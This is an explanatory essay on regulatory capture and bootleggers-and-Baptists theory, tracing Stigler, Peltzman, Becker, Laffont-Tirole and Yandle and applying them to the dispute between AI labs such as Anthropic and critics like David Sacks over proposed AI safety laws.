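# Bootleggers-and-Baptists and regulatory capture theory applied to AI safety coalitions

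## The accusation and the terms it uses

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. "Bootleggers and Baptists" is the economist Bruce Yandle's name for a coalition in which moral campaigners and firms that stand to profit support the same rule. The economist George Stigler had already argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Economists developed these ideas by studying industries such as trucking and railways. Opponents of AI safety rules now use them to argue that such rules mainly benefit the companies asking for them.

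The argument came up again on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei asked Congress for a law that would, among other things, make companies assess the risks of their most advanced models and submit those models to outside testing, and let the government block a model's training or release. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small developers cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic a year earlier, in a post recorded in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). The charge is often made without a supporting argument. For example, *AI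 Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the labs' pleas and adds only that perhaps they just want "to cement their market position and block new competitors".

AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), so both sides of this quarrel are mostly predicting the effects of rules that do not exist yet.

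### The parties

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their requests for regulation attract suspicion because they sell the product that would be regulated. They ask for different things. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared ceilings on how capable AI may become, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Amodei explains the motive by arguing that a careful company can pull the rest of the industry toward safer practice. Amodei writes that this pull is stronger when the company is ahead, but concedes in the same sentence that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

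Safety advocates seek rules or limits on AI to prevent severe harm, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that its makers can no longer control. Some of them work inside the labs. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new frontier models entirely. Other supporters of regulation keep their distance from the companies. When technology executives called for rules in September 2026, Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) reported that critics responded by urging lawmakers to listen to independent experts.

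Accelerationists want AI developed fast and with few legal limits. The word here describes a position, and some people who hold it would not call themselves accelerationists. Some also accept some rules. Sacks wrote in October 2026 that some ideas in a draft bill he attributes to Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". The post is reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

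Critics make the accusation on behalf of start-ups and developers of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Sacks worries in particular about the many small custom models that businesses now build for their own use. Safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, especially downloadable ones, because users can remove most of their safeguards. Exempting small developers from a rule protects competition, but it may also exempt some of the models the advocates worry about.

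### What a taxi licence can teach

In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) defines regulation as all taxes and subsidies, and legal controls over prices, entry and other economic activity. A taxi licence, for example, is a control on entry. In New York, the licence takes the form of a medallion, a metal plate that gives one vehicle the right to pick up passengers who hail it in the street.

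The city had public reasons for restricting these plates. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, Bagchi recounts that easy entry into the trade had led to congestion, fare-cutting wars and unsafe, sometimes illegal, conduct, and that the Depression worsened these problems by pushing unemployed workers into the trade. In 1937 the city froze the number of licences at 13,595. Some went unused, and the total stayed at 11,787 from the early 1940s until the 1990s while the city grew.

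According to the public-interest view of regulation, that first part of the story explains the regulation. The market was failing, the public wanted it corrected, and the government acted. Posner contrasts this view with a family of "capture" theories ("a poor term but one that will do for now"), which hold that governments supply regulation because interest groups press for it to raise their members' incomes. Putting numbers on the restriction helps show what a group of licence holders might be pressing for.

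Macmillan's *Controlling Quantities*, a textbook chapter, works through a simplified case of taxi licensing. Without a limit, passengers take 10 million rides a year at $5 each. The city then caps rides at 8 million. At that quantity, passengers will pay $6 a ride, while drivers would accept $4. The $2 difference goes to the licence's owner, whether the owner drives the cab or leases the licence to someone else. Economists call this $2 a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay. Over 8 million rides, it comes to $16 million a year. The cap also prevents 2 million rides a year, nearly all of which would have benefited both passengers and drivers.

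The cap creates a rent only because it is lower than the number of rides people wanted to take. If the city had set it at 12 million rides, above that number, the licence would have had no extra value.

Firms already in a market are its incumbents, and a barrier to entry is a cost or requirement that a newcomer must meet before competing with them. New York's taxi medallions were such a barrier. Bagchi finds that the type held by fleet owners sold for $1.2 million in 2013. After the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft began competing with taxis, the price fell to about $625,000 by the end of 2016. Bagchi is cautious about the cause because the city changed several taxi rules in the same years, but prices tended to fall as more people searched online for "Uber". This is what one would expect if much of a medallion's value had come from keeping rivals out.

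People who hold a rent have reason to defend it. Rent-seeking is the effort to win or keep such income through politics, rather than by serving customers better. When New York decided in 2004 to add 900 taxis, one driver who had borrowed to buy a medallion complained that the new cabs would devalue it. According to Macmillan, the city raised fares by 25% that year to placate medallion owners.

Public choice is the study of politics on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests, much as buyers and sellers do. A public-choice economist looking at the medallion would ask who gained from the freeze, how much, and how well organised they were. A few thousand owners each had a great deal at stake, while a passenger lost a dollar a ride. The approach also fills a gap that Posner finds in the public-interest view, which doesn't explain how a public need becomes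 legislation. But an analyst who assumes self-interest from the start will find a self-interested story for almost any rule, and so needs an independent way of checking it.

### The rules in dispute

"AI safety rules" covers measures that differ a good deal in cost and in who would bear it.

- Transparency duties require a developer to disclose how it assesses and manages risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is the example that Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, examines a year after its passage.
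- Under pre-release testing or review, outsiders examine a model before the developer puts it to use. Amodei wants government agencies, or companies they license, to test for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.
- With licensing, a developer needs official permission before it may train or release a model. Sacks's phrase for Amodei's approach is a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences.
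- Liability makes a developer pay for harm its model causes, and leaves the judgment to a court after the event.
- Agreed limits on capability are ceilings that every lab would observe until it could show adequate safeguards.

The last of these is the least developed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

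The categories also overlap. Amodei proposes a testing rule that would let the government block a release, which in practice is close to requiring a licence.

Nothing on this list fixes the number of AI developers the way a medallion system fixes the number of cabs. A hairdresser's licence is a closer parallel. Anyone may apply, but newcomers must first pay for training, and established hairdressers gain to the extent that the expense deters people. If AI rules produce a rent, it will probably come from the cost of complying. A ceiling on capability might even hurt the incumbents, since it would stop the most advanced lab first and give slower rivals time to catch up.

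### Motive, effect and merit

The accusation conflates three questions that need different kinds of evidence: why someone supports a rule, who gains from it, and whether it is a good rule.

Motive is the hardest to establish from outside. Amodei argues that binding law is needed because one company's defection would put the public at risk even if every other lab behaved well. A person who sincerely believes this could also expect to profit from the law, and their argument would read the same either way. A company's sacrifices for its stated cause are better evidence of motive than its statements, though companies choose which sacrifices to publicise.

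Judging a rule's effect means tracing its costs. Suppose, to illustrate Sacks's point about fixed costs, that a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, puts Anthropic on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so the company would spend less than a hundredth of one per cent of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half, unless the law exempted it. In Kahn's account, Amodei replies to Sacks that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured do exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei says that whether AI regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks does not think the exemptions will hold. The October draft applied to models trained with more than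 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and he predicted that this threshold would in time catch companies far from the frontier. This disagreement is about the threshold and which companies it will eventually cover, and it does not depend on anyone's sincerity.

The law might also burden Anthropic. Stanton reports that the company already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later ones. The pause Amodei suggested to Congress would last 60 to 90 days.

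A rule has merit if it prevents enough harm to justify the burden it places on everyone, including competitors and customers. Incumbents can gain from a good rule, as they did in the Alaskan crab fishery. Macmillan describes how boats raced to land their catch before the fleet reached its overall limit, often overloaded and in dangerous seas, with an average of 7.3 deaths a year. In 2006 regulators gave each boat its own share of the catch, which the owner could sell. Owners of bigger boats bought out the smaller ones, and the fleet shrank from more than 250 boats to about 60. The price of snow crab rose from nearly $3 a pound in 2005 to nearly $7 in 2011. The season also lengthened, the crab population grew, and the larger boats were much less likely to capsize. Someone who looked only at who gained would miss these benefits and see a textbook cartel.

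People in the AI debate answer the three questions in different combinations. Sacks allows that some of the proposed rules have merit but objects to how far they reach. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), the columnist Timothy Noah considers it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. His distrust of the labs concerns who should write the rules.

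Motive does bear on the merit of a warning when outsiders cannot judge the danger for themselves and must rely on what the labs tell them, as is common in AI policy. It then matters a great deal whether the labs gain by exaggerating. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that there needs to be "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". More independent expertise would reduce the need to guess at Amodei's reasons.

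The definition of "regulatory capture" given at the outset comes from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two scholars of regulation. It requires that the industry meant to bend the rule and acted to do so, that the rule came to serve the industry, and that the public was worse served as a result. A critic who shows only that Anthropic would profit from a testing law has met only the second requirement.

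## Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation

In December 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, wrote to the railroad president Charles E. Perkins. Olney advised Perkins not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, the 1887 law that set up a federal commission to supervise the railroads. The wise course, he wrote, was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Olney thought that the courts had left the commission with little power, but that its existence satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision. He also expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" more and more as it aged, and so to shield the companies from harsher laws.

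Critics of regulation have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter records one interested observer's prediction and does not show that the commission later acted as predicted.

The letter influenced two political scientists who developed Olney's hunch into an academic argument. Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the commission had come to depend on the railroads for political support and favoured them in return. Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory agencies go through a life cycle, starting out zealous and ending up protecting the industry. The historian Gabriel Kolko went further in 1963, arguing that big business had wanted much of the federal regulation of the early twentieth century. None of them offered a general theory of why regulation came to favour industry. In Alan Altshuler's account, the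 political scientists of the 1950s described the phenomenon, and Stigler, at the University of Chicago, supplied an economic explanation about two decades later.

### What an industry wants from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler proposed that regulation is generally acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Bernstein's agencies start out serving the public and later drift, whereas Stigler's industry gets the regulation it wants from the beginning. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them because those industries had lost a political contest that others won.

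In Stigler's theory, politicians sell regulation and industries buy it. The state can offer its power to coerce, which no private firm has. It can tax people, forbid them to enter a trade, or tell them what to charge. Stigler identified four uses of this power that an industry might want.

The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from government is a subsidy. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, some of it for airlines that carried no mail. But a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then claim a share of it. Stigler argued that this was why American oil refiners preferred quotas on imported oil to cash, which they would have had to share with every new refinery. The quotas raised what consumers paid by $5 billion a year or more, although he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well.

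Control over entry avoids that problem, and Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 16,003 in 1967, while the freight they hauled grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year. Rules can also let new firms in but keep them small. For instance, savings and loan associations competed for deposits through the dividends they paid, but a new one could not offer more than the going local rate.

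An industry also cares about other industries' products. Butter producers want to suppress margarine, a substitute, and to encourage the production of bread, which people eat with butter. Similarly, airlines supported federal subsidies for airports because flights need airports.

Finally, an industry may want the government to fix its prices. Barriers to entry are not always enough to keep prices up, because existing firms can still undercut each other. A licensed trucking company, for example, could buy more trucks.

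However, politics changes what an industry gets from regulation. Small firms have more influence over legislators than their output would suggest, so they do better under regulation than in an open market. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest 3.8%. Official procedure also costs money. Stigler cites a study that found natural gas was 5 to 6% more expensive where sales needed federal review. Regulation also gives outsiders a say. Television companies would have earned more if regulators had not spread channels across so many small towns. Critics accuse AI safety rules of favouring the largest firms, but Stigler expected politics to tilt benefits toward smaller ones, at least in industries with many members.

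### What politicians want, and why the losers stay quiet

In return, a political party needs votes and resources such as campaign contributions, a businessman's time running a fund-raising committee, and jobs for party workers. Stigler conjectured that some of the payment reaches legislators through their outside careers. He suggested that so many legislators are lawyers because everyone needs lawyers, so a company can send work to a congressman's firm without offering a bribe.

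It is puzzling that an industry can win such regulation, since it gains less than everyone else loses and the losers have more votes. Stigler thought voters who understood the oil quotas would have rejected them in a referendum.

Suppose a proposed rule would raise the profits of five firms by $20 million each and cost ten million buyers $15 each in higher prices. The firms gain $100 million, the buyers lose $150 million, and society is $50 million worse off. A firm that spends $1 million on lobbying comes out ahead if the money raises the rule's chance of passing by more than 5 percentage points. A buyer who spends $1 opposing the rule would have to lower that chance by nearly 7 points to come out ahead, and $1 is too little to do that. Reading about the proposal may itself take more than $15 worth of the buyer's time.

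If each buyer gave a dollar, together they could fund a $10 million campaign to save $150 million. But each would do better by keeping the dollar and letting the others pay, because defeating the rule would benefit every buyer, including those who gave nothing. Economists call this free riding, and Mancur Olson built a theory of groups around it in 1965. The five firms face the same temptation, but four of them will notice if the fifth doesn't pay. One firm might even fund a $10 million campaign alone if it thought the campaign had a better than even chance of deciding the outcome.

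Economists describe such a rule as having concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. This imbalance also affects how legislators vote. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten organised enemies, each ready to fund a challenger, and gains little support from the public, most of whom never heard of the proposals. Stigler did not think that every large industry could get whatever it wanted. He also admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and he offered the idea that a more concentrated industry can put more into a campaign only as a plausible conjecture.

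In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, a study of regulatory failure after the 2008 financial crisis and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Shapiro (2012) accepts much of this reasoning but explains why it often fails to predict what governments do. Public-interest groups have found sponsors and other ways to organise people with small stakes. Some officials want to protect the public. And a politician can build a career on a cause that nobody has organised, in effect by telling ten million buyers about their $15 and asking for their votes. These gaps in the theory are large, given how many rules legislatures have passed over an industry's strong objections.

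### Lorries and licences

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law, starting with weight limits on trucks. Trucks began to take freight from the railroads in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s every state had such limits. The railroads' influence was obvious in a few places. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

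For the country as a whole, Stigler used a statistical method called regression to estimate how states' weight limits in 1932–33 varied with each of three factors while holding the other two fixed. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, so limits should be looser where farms had more trucks. Railroads feared trucks mainly on short journeys, so limits should be tighter where the average rail haul was short. The public worried about damage to roads, so limits should be looser where more of the roads had a hard surface.

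The results for four-wheel trucks across all 48 states fit the theory. States with an average rail haul 100 miles longer tended to have weight limits about 2,900 pounds higher, when limits ranged from 13,400 pounds in Louisiana to 33,600 in New York. The three factors together accounted for half the variation among states for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler reported all three factors as statistically significant, but the road-surface estimate for six-wheel trucks was only 1.15 times its standard error, well short of the usual threshold of about two.

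Thomas Gale Moore, an economist at the Hoover Institution, confirms that the railroads campaigned to restrain trucking before Congress put it under federal control in 1935. The railroads fairly clearly wanted tight limits on trucks, but it is harder to infer from Stigler's figures whether they got them. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report that the same pattern could also arise without railroad influence, because thinly populated states need longer rail hauls to reach their people and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. One of Stigler's own three factors, the state of the roads, is also a public-interest consideration, and for four-wheel trucks it worked about as well as the other two.

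In the other study, Stigler examined when states began to license occupations. A licence is a strong barrier to entry, since practising without one is a crime. For eleven occupations, from lawyers to embalmers, he recorded the year each state first regulated entry. If occupations gain licensing through political strength, then states should have acted earlier where an occupation had more members, and so more votes, and where more of its members lived in large cities, which makes organising easier.

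Stigler called the results "not robust". He counted nine of the 22 estimates as significant, all in the expected direction. City living and an occupation's size together explained a third of the variation for veterinarians and under 1% for embalmers. When he pooled the occupations, city living still predicted earlier licensing but size did not.

A comparison of licensed and unlicensed professions in 1960 gave Stigler a little more evidence. Average incomes were $8,741 in the licensed professions and $5,768 in the unlicensed ones, though a licence might be a cause of high income as well as a result of it. Only about 40% of licensed professionals worked for an employer, against nearly 90% of the unlicensed. This fits the theory, because an employer of many engineers loses a lot if licensing raises their pay and so has a strong reason to oppose it, while a dentist's patients each lose very little.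 Veterinarians were unusual in having organised customers, livestock farmers, and they were licensed later in states with more livestock per rural resident.

A public-interest explanation could also fit this evidence. Carrigan and Coglianese note that the public may have most needed protection from bad practitioners in cities and in places with many practitioners. Judges of the period seem to have looked for such a need. Kanazawa's *The Efficiency of Occupational Licensing during the Gilded and Progressive Eras* found that they more often upheld licensing laws for occupations whose customers could not easily judge quality. Carpenter and Moss object more generally to inferring a rule's purpose from its effects.

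So the paper owes its influence more to its reasoning than to its evidence. Carrigan and Coglianese count over 90 articles that cited it in 2012 alone, and note that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler closed by mocking economists who scolded the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads, writing that they might as well criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that anyone who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for their services to the industry.

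### Peltzman's compromise price

If politicians sell regulation, it is not obvious why an industry would ever get less than everything it wants. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, answered this in 1976 by giving consumers some political weight. In his model, a single regulator represents both politicians and officials and sets a price to win as much political support as possible.

Write that support as M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because buyers resent it, and rises with profit, because the industry is grateful. Profit depends on the price as well. It starts at zero when the price just covers costs, which is where competition would put it, and climbs to a peak at the price a monopolist would choose. A small increase in price therefore changes support in two ways, by angering buyers and by enriching the industry. At the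 best price for the regulator the two effects cancel:

∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = 0

which rearranges to

dπ/dp = −(∂M/∂p) ÷ (∂M/∂π)

The right-hand side is positive, since ∂M/∂p is negative and ∂M/∂π is positive. So dπ/dp is positive, which means profit is still rising with price at the price the regulator picks. Profit stops rising at the monopoly price, so the regulator's price must be below it.

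Suppose, for example, that each unit costs $20 to make and that buyers take (100 − p) thousand units at a price of p dollars. Competition would bring the price to $20, and a monopolist would charge $60. Suppose also that the regulator gains one point of support for each $1,000 of industry profit and loses 40 points for each dollar the price rises above $20.

| Price | Industry profit | Support gained from industry | Support lost among buyers | Net support |
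|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 | $700,000 | 700 | 400 | 300 |
| $40 | $1,200,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| $50 | $1,500,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| $60 | $1,600,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

The regulator picks $40. Raising the price from $50 to $60 would earn the industry only another $100,000 but would anger buyers as much as any other $10 increase. The model implies partial capture because the last step toward the monopoly price is worth very little to the industry, which makes it a poor trade for a politician as long as buyers have any influence.

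The competitive price is a less secure lower limit. It holds as a corner case if buyers are strong enough. In this example, the regulator would stay at $20 if the penalty were 80 points or more for each dollar. Between the extremes, the price depends on the political strength of each side.

The same $40 price can also be good or bad for buyers, depending on what they would have paid without regulation. It is double what a competitive industry would have charged, but a third less than a monopoly would have charged, and the monopoly would have been better off without regulation. Regulation can therefore leave the public better off even when the industry influences the regulator. Something similar may be true even of Olney's railroads. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* explains the act's limits on short-haul rates as a response to several interests, and some shippers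 were among the winners.

### Becker and the cost of waste

In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, a review of the field, Peltzman (1989) names one major development of Stigler's theory after his own, a 1983 article by Gary Becker. Becker largely left the politician out. In his model, groups put pressure on the government, policy reflects the balance of that pressure, and each group decides how much to spend given what the others are doing.

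Because groups compete, good organisation helps a group only if its rivals are less well organised. Becker's more surprising result is that more wasteful rules meet more resistance. In the earlier example, buyers lost $150 million and firms gained $100 million. Economists call the other $50 million, which nobody received, the deadweight loss. If a clumsier version of the rule cost buyers $300 million for the same gain, the firms would have no more reason to push for it, but the buyers would have twice as much reason to resist. A version that cost buyers only $105 million would meet less resistance than either.

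In Becker's model, wasteful rules are therefore at a political disadvantage, other things being equal, and rules that fix a real market failure have an advantage, because their winners gain more than their losers lose. Becker could explain with one model why governments sometimes correct market failures and sometimes favour the powerful. Free riding still matters, so a bad rule will pass if the people it harms are scattered enough. Interest groups may also respond to each other less than Becker supposed. Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* found that groups lobbying over the American endangered species list respond to costs and benefits, but did not find that they adjust to each other's pressure in the way the theory requires.

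Deregulation tested this line of work in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the United States removed many of the controls on airlines, trucking and other industries that had been Stigler's best examples. Carrigan and Coglianese say this is hard to reconcile with his emphasis on barriers to entry, and add that he did not foresee the new environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. A defender can reply, following Becker, that the old rules had become too wasteful to keep. But that reply has the usual problem with assuming self-interest, because the theory now explains both why a rule was adopted and why it was removed.

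### Laffont and Tirole on what the regulator doesn't know

Stigler barely distinguished the legislators who write a law from the officials who apply it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models Congress, an agency that works for it, and a regulated firm that has information neither of them has.

Suppose a company provides a public service at a cost of either $60 million or $80 million a year, and only the company knows which. To be sure of getting the service, Congress has to offer $80 million, so a company with low costs keeps the extra $20 million. It earns this rent only because Congress doesn't know its costs. Congress therefore sets up an agency to investigate. If the agency finds proof that costs are low and reports it, the company loses the $20 million, so the company would give the officials up to $20 million in favours to hide the proof.

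Congress can reward officials for reporting what they find, but this costs money. It can also give the company less to hide by reimbursing most of its actual costs instead of paying a fixed price, so that the company keeps little of any saving. But the company then has less reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole show that the threat of capture pushes a well-designed system toward these weaker incentives, so the public pays something for the risk even when no official ever does the company a favour.

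They also find that a group has more power when it benefits from Congress remaining uninformed. The company gains when an official withholds a report, whereas its customers would gain from publication and so have no use for the official's silence. Power therefore depends on more than how much each side is willing to spend. This is the model's biggest departure from Stigler's market for regulation.

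De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may do better by offering officials well-paid jobs later than by offering cash, because hiring is public and the next official can see that leniency was rewarded. Shapiro describes how capture can happen without any favours. Companies supply so much of the information an agency sees that officials who sincerely want to protect the public may still adopt the industry's preferred policy.

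### What to expect of a new, fast-changing industry

Stigler studied stable industries. Dentists in 1960 expected to practise for decades, and the service a truck licence covered hardly changed from year to year. His theory predicts that an industry whose products soon become outdated will demand different regulation.

Price-fixing should be rare among AI companies. Stigler thought it impossible in the used-car market, where every car differs in quality and price, and it is similarly difficult for AI models, which improve every few months.

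A barrier to entry is worth less if it protects a product that will not last. At an interest rate of 10%, a rule that brings a firm $20 million a year is worth about $189 million today if it lasts thirty years and about $35 million if it lasts two. Firms should therefore put little effort into rules about particular products and more into rules about who may operate at all, such as licences or costly procedures that apply to every new version. Even these are worth seeking only if the firm expects to stay in the market. Stigler likewise argued that members of an occupation gain more from controlling entry the longer they stay in it. A leading company that might lose its place within a few years should hesitate before supporting a barrier that could later work against it.

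Customers may also oppose regulation more strongly than taxi passengers do. If many of them are businesses, they will resist rules that raise their costs, as employers of engineers did. Older industries that fear the newcomer may be the first to ask for regulation, as the railroads were when they faced competition from trucks.

Laffont and Tirole's model, by contrast, predicts that when products change fast, industry will strongly influence the technical content of the rules, even where control of entry is not worth much. Officials' knowledge goes out of date, so they rely more on companies to tell them what the product can do and what it would cost to make it safe. That influence could make the rules expensive for newcomers or too weak to constrain anyone. A company will prefer weak rules if complying with strict ones would cost it more than it would be likely to lose to competitors under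 weak ones.

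## Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined the White House's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, convinced that regulators needed lessons in economics. As an academic he had collected examples of rules that cost a great deal and achieved little. For instance, carmakers had to fit catalytic converters, which worked only with unleaded petrol. Unleaded cost more, so some drivers bought leaded, ruined the converters and added to the pollution.

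At the council, Yandle reviewed rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other agencies had proposed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the 1983 article that introduced the theory, he recounts his surprise that many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics and that companies did not always object to expensive rules. Some company representatives were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

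In an interview quoted in *Bruce Yandle on Environmental Economics* (2011), Yandle recalled that the EPA's analysis of its proposed copper smelter standards ended by predicting that nobody would ever build another copper smelter in the United States. A company that already owned one would have to pay for pollution controls but would never face a new American competitor.

Yandle returned to his university unable to explain what he had seen. He had assumed that regulators were trying to keep society's costs down but kept making mistakes. He then dropped that assumption and considered that they might be keeping their own costs down. A simple rule that treats everyone alike leaves an official fewer decisions to get wrong, is easier to enforce, and looks fair. Officials also have reason to avoid upsetting a legislator whose district depends on the industry. Companies and workers want protection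 from competition, new technology and losses, and a well-designed rule can provide it while appearing to serve only the public.

### Two supporters for one law

The name comes from laws, most common in the American South, that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because they had no legal competitors on that day. Officials were content because the laws were easy to administer. Yandle chose Baptists for the alliteration and has said Methodists would have done just as well.

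It is hard to show that real bootleggers helped get such laws passed. National Prohibition made criminals rich, but the writer Daniel Okrent, quoted in *"Blue Laws" and Other Cases of Bootlegger/Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* (Gohmann and Smith, 2021), doubts that anyone will find a cancelled cheque to a politician signed "Alphonse Capone".

In the model, the two groups give the politician different kinds of help. Voters may resent a law that inconveniences them, so the politician needs a reason to give in public. As Russ Roberts points out on Econlib, no politician proposes a ban on Sunday liquor sales to enrich bootleggers. But a politician can propose one in the name of morality, and the Baptists supply that argument and make it believable by supporting the law. The bootleggers supply campaign money out of the profit they expect from the law.

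The two groups also focus on different parts of the law. Bootleggers care about the details, and want a ban on *selling* alcohol on Sundays because a ban on drinking it would reduce their sales. Baptists might support either ban. Once the law is in force, Baptists watch for violations and complain about them, so the bootleggers get free enforcement against their competitors.

The groups do not need to meet, or even like each other, for this to happen. In *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle*, a 2020 collection, Boudreaux and Meiners call the combination "often unintentional". They summarise work by Yandle and Andrew Morriss on how anti-smoking campaigners who loathed the tobacco industry helped produce rules that profited it.

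### What the model adds to Stigler

Yandle's original article said that interest groups do best when they can attach themselves to a public concern. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) made the stronger claim that lasting social regulation (rules on matters such as health and the environment) emerges when it is "demanded by both of two distinctly different groups". On this view, neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough alone. Yandle called this a footnote to the work of Stigler and Peltzman.

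Peltzman's model helps show what the footnote changes. In the earlier example, the regulator settled on a price of $40. Suppose campaigners now persuade buyers that the higher price pays for cleaner air, so that the regulator loses 20 points of support for each dollar above $20 instead of 40. The regulator now does best at $50, with a net gain of 900 points, compared with 800 at $40 or $60. The industry's profit rises from $1.2 million to $1.5 million, although it spends no more on politics. Whether buyers are worse off depends on whether the air is actually cleaner and how much they value that.

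Stigler's theory was mainly about who gains from regulation, while Yandle's also predicts what form the rules will take. A government that wants less pollution could tax each ton of it, set a limit and let each company find the cheapest way to comply, or require every company to install a particular device. Yandle suggests that firms rarely if ever lobby for more taxes. He expects established firms to favour the device requirement, especially if they already use the device or own its patent, and to favour stricter terms for new plants than for old ones.

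Environmentalists and industry often want the same kind of rule for different reasons. Before the federal statutes of the 1970s, people harmed by pollution could sue under common law, and judges sometimes shut polluters down. Environmentalists found it easier to lobby Congress than fifty state legislatures, and easier to prove that a factory had broken a technical rule than that it had caused damage. National industries preferred a uniform standard to unpredictable judges, and could use it to keep newcomers out. Regulators, who like simple rules, also had reason to accept this design.

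The model also explains why rules last. Anyone who wants to repeal one must defeat both groups, and companies that generally favor deregulation may still defend the rule that protects them. Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which draws on her years in government, finds that such coalitions often resist particular efforts to deregulate for this reason.

Yandle thought that rules become vulnerable when something outside politics changes what the protected firms want. AT&T's telephone monopoly, for example, kept competitors out but also barred the company from other businesses. As microwave and satellite technology developed, those businesses began to look more profitable than the monopoly. Yandle's argument offers an explanation for some of the deregulation that was hard to reconcile with Stigler's theory.

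Indiana's ban on Sunday alcohol sales ended after its commercial supporters changed sides. Gohmann and Smith describe how liquor stores had opposed Sunday sales because they would have had to pay staff for an extra day while selling little more. The stores also had the exclusive right to sell cold beer. In 2018, as grocery chains pressed for change, the liquor stores accepted Sunday sales and kept their cold-beer monopoly.

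### Four kinds of coalition

In 2014 Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, published a book on the theory, *Bootleggers & Baptists*. They distinguish four ways the groups can interact, and Sloboda (2017) illustrates these with examples in a review of the book.

- In a non-cooperative coalition, the groups pursue similar ends without working together. A split within an industry can produce one, as when firms with new technology side with campaigners against firms that use the old.
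- In a covert one, the bootlegger borrows the Baptist's language. An industry might ask for limits on imports, for example, on the grounds that foreign goods are shoddy and consumers need protection.
- A cooperative coalition works together openly. Large retailers, insurers, unions and health campaigners did so in support of the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance law of 2010. The Carolina Journal adds that the bootleggers may support the Baptist groups directly.
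- In a coordinated coalition, a political leader brings the groups together. President Clinton did this with the housing industry and campaigners for home ownership, who then pressed for changes to lending standards.

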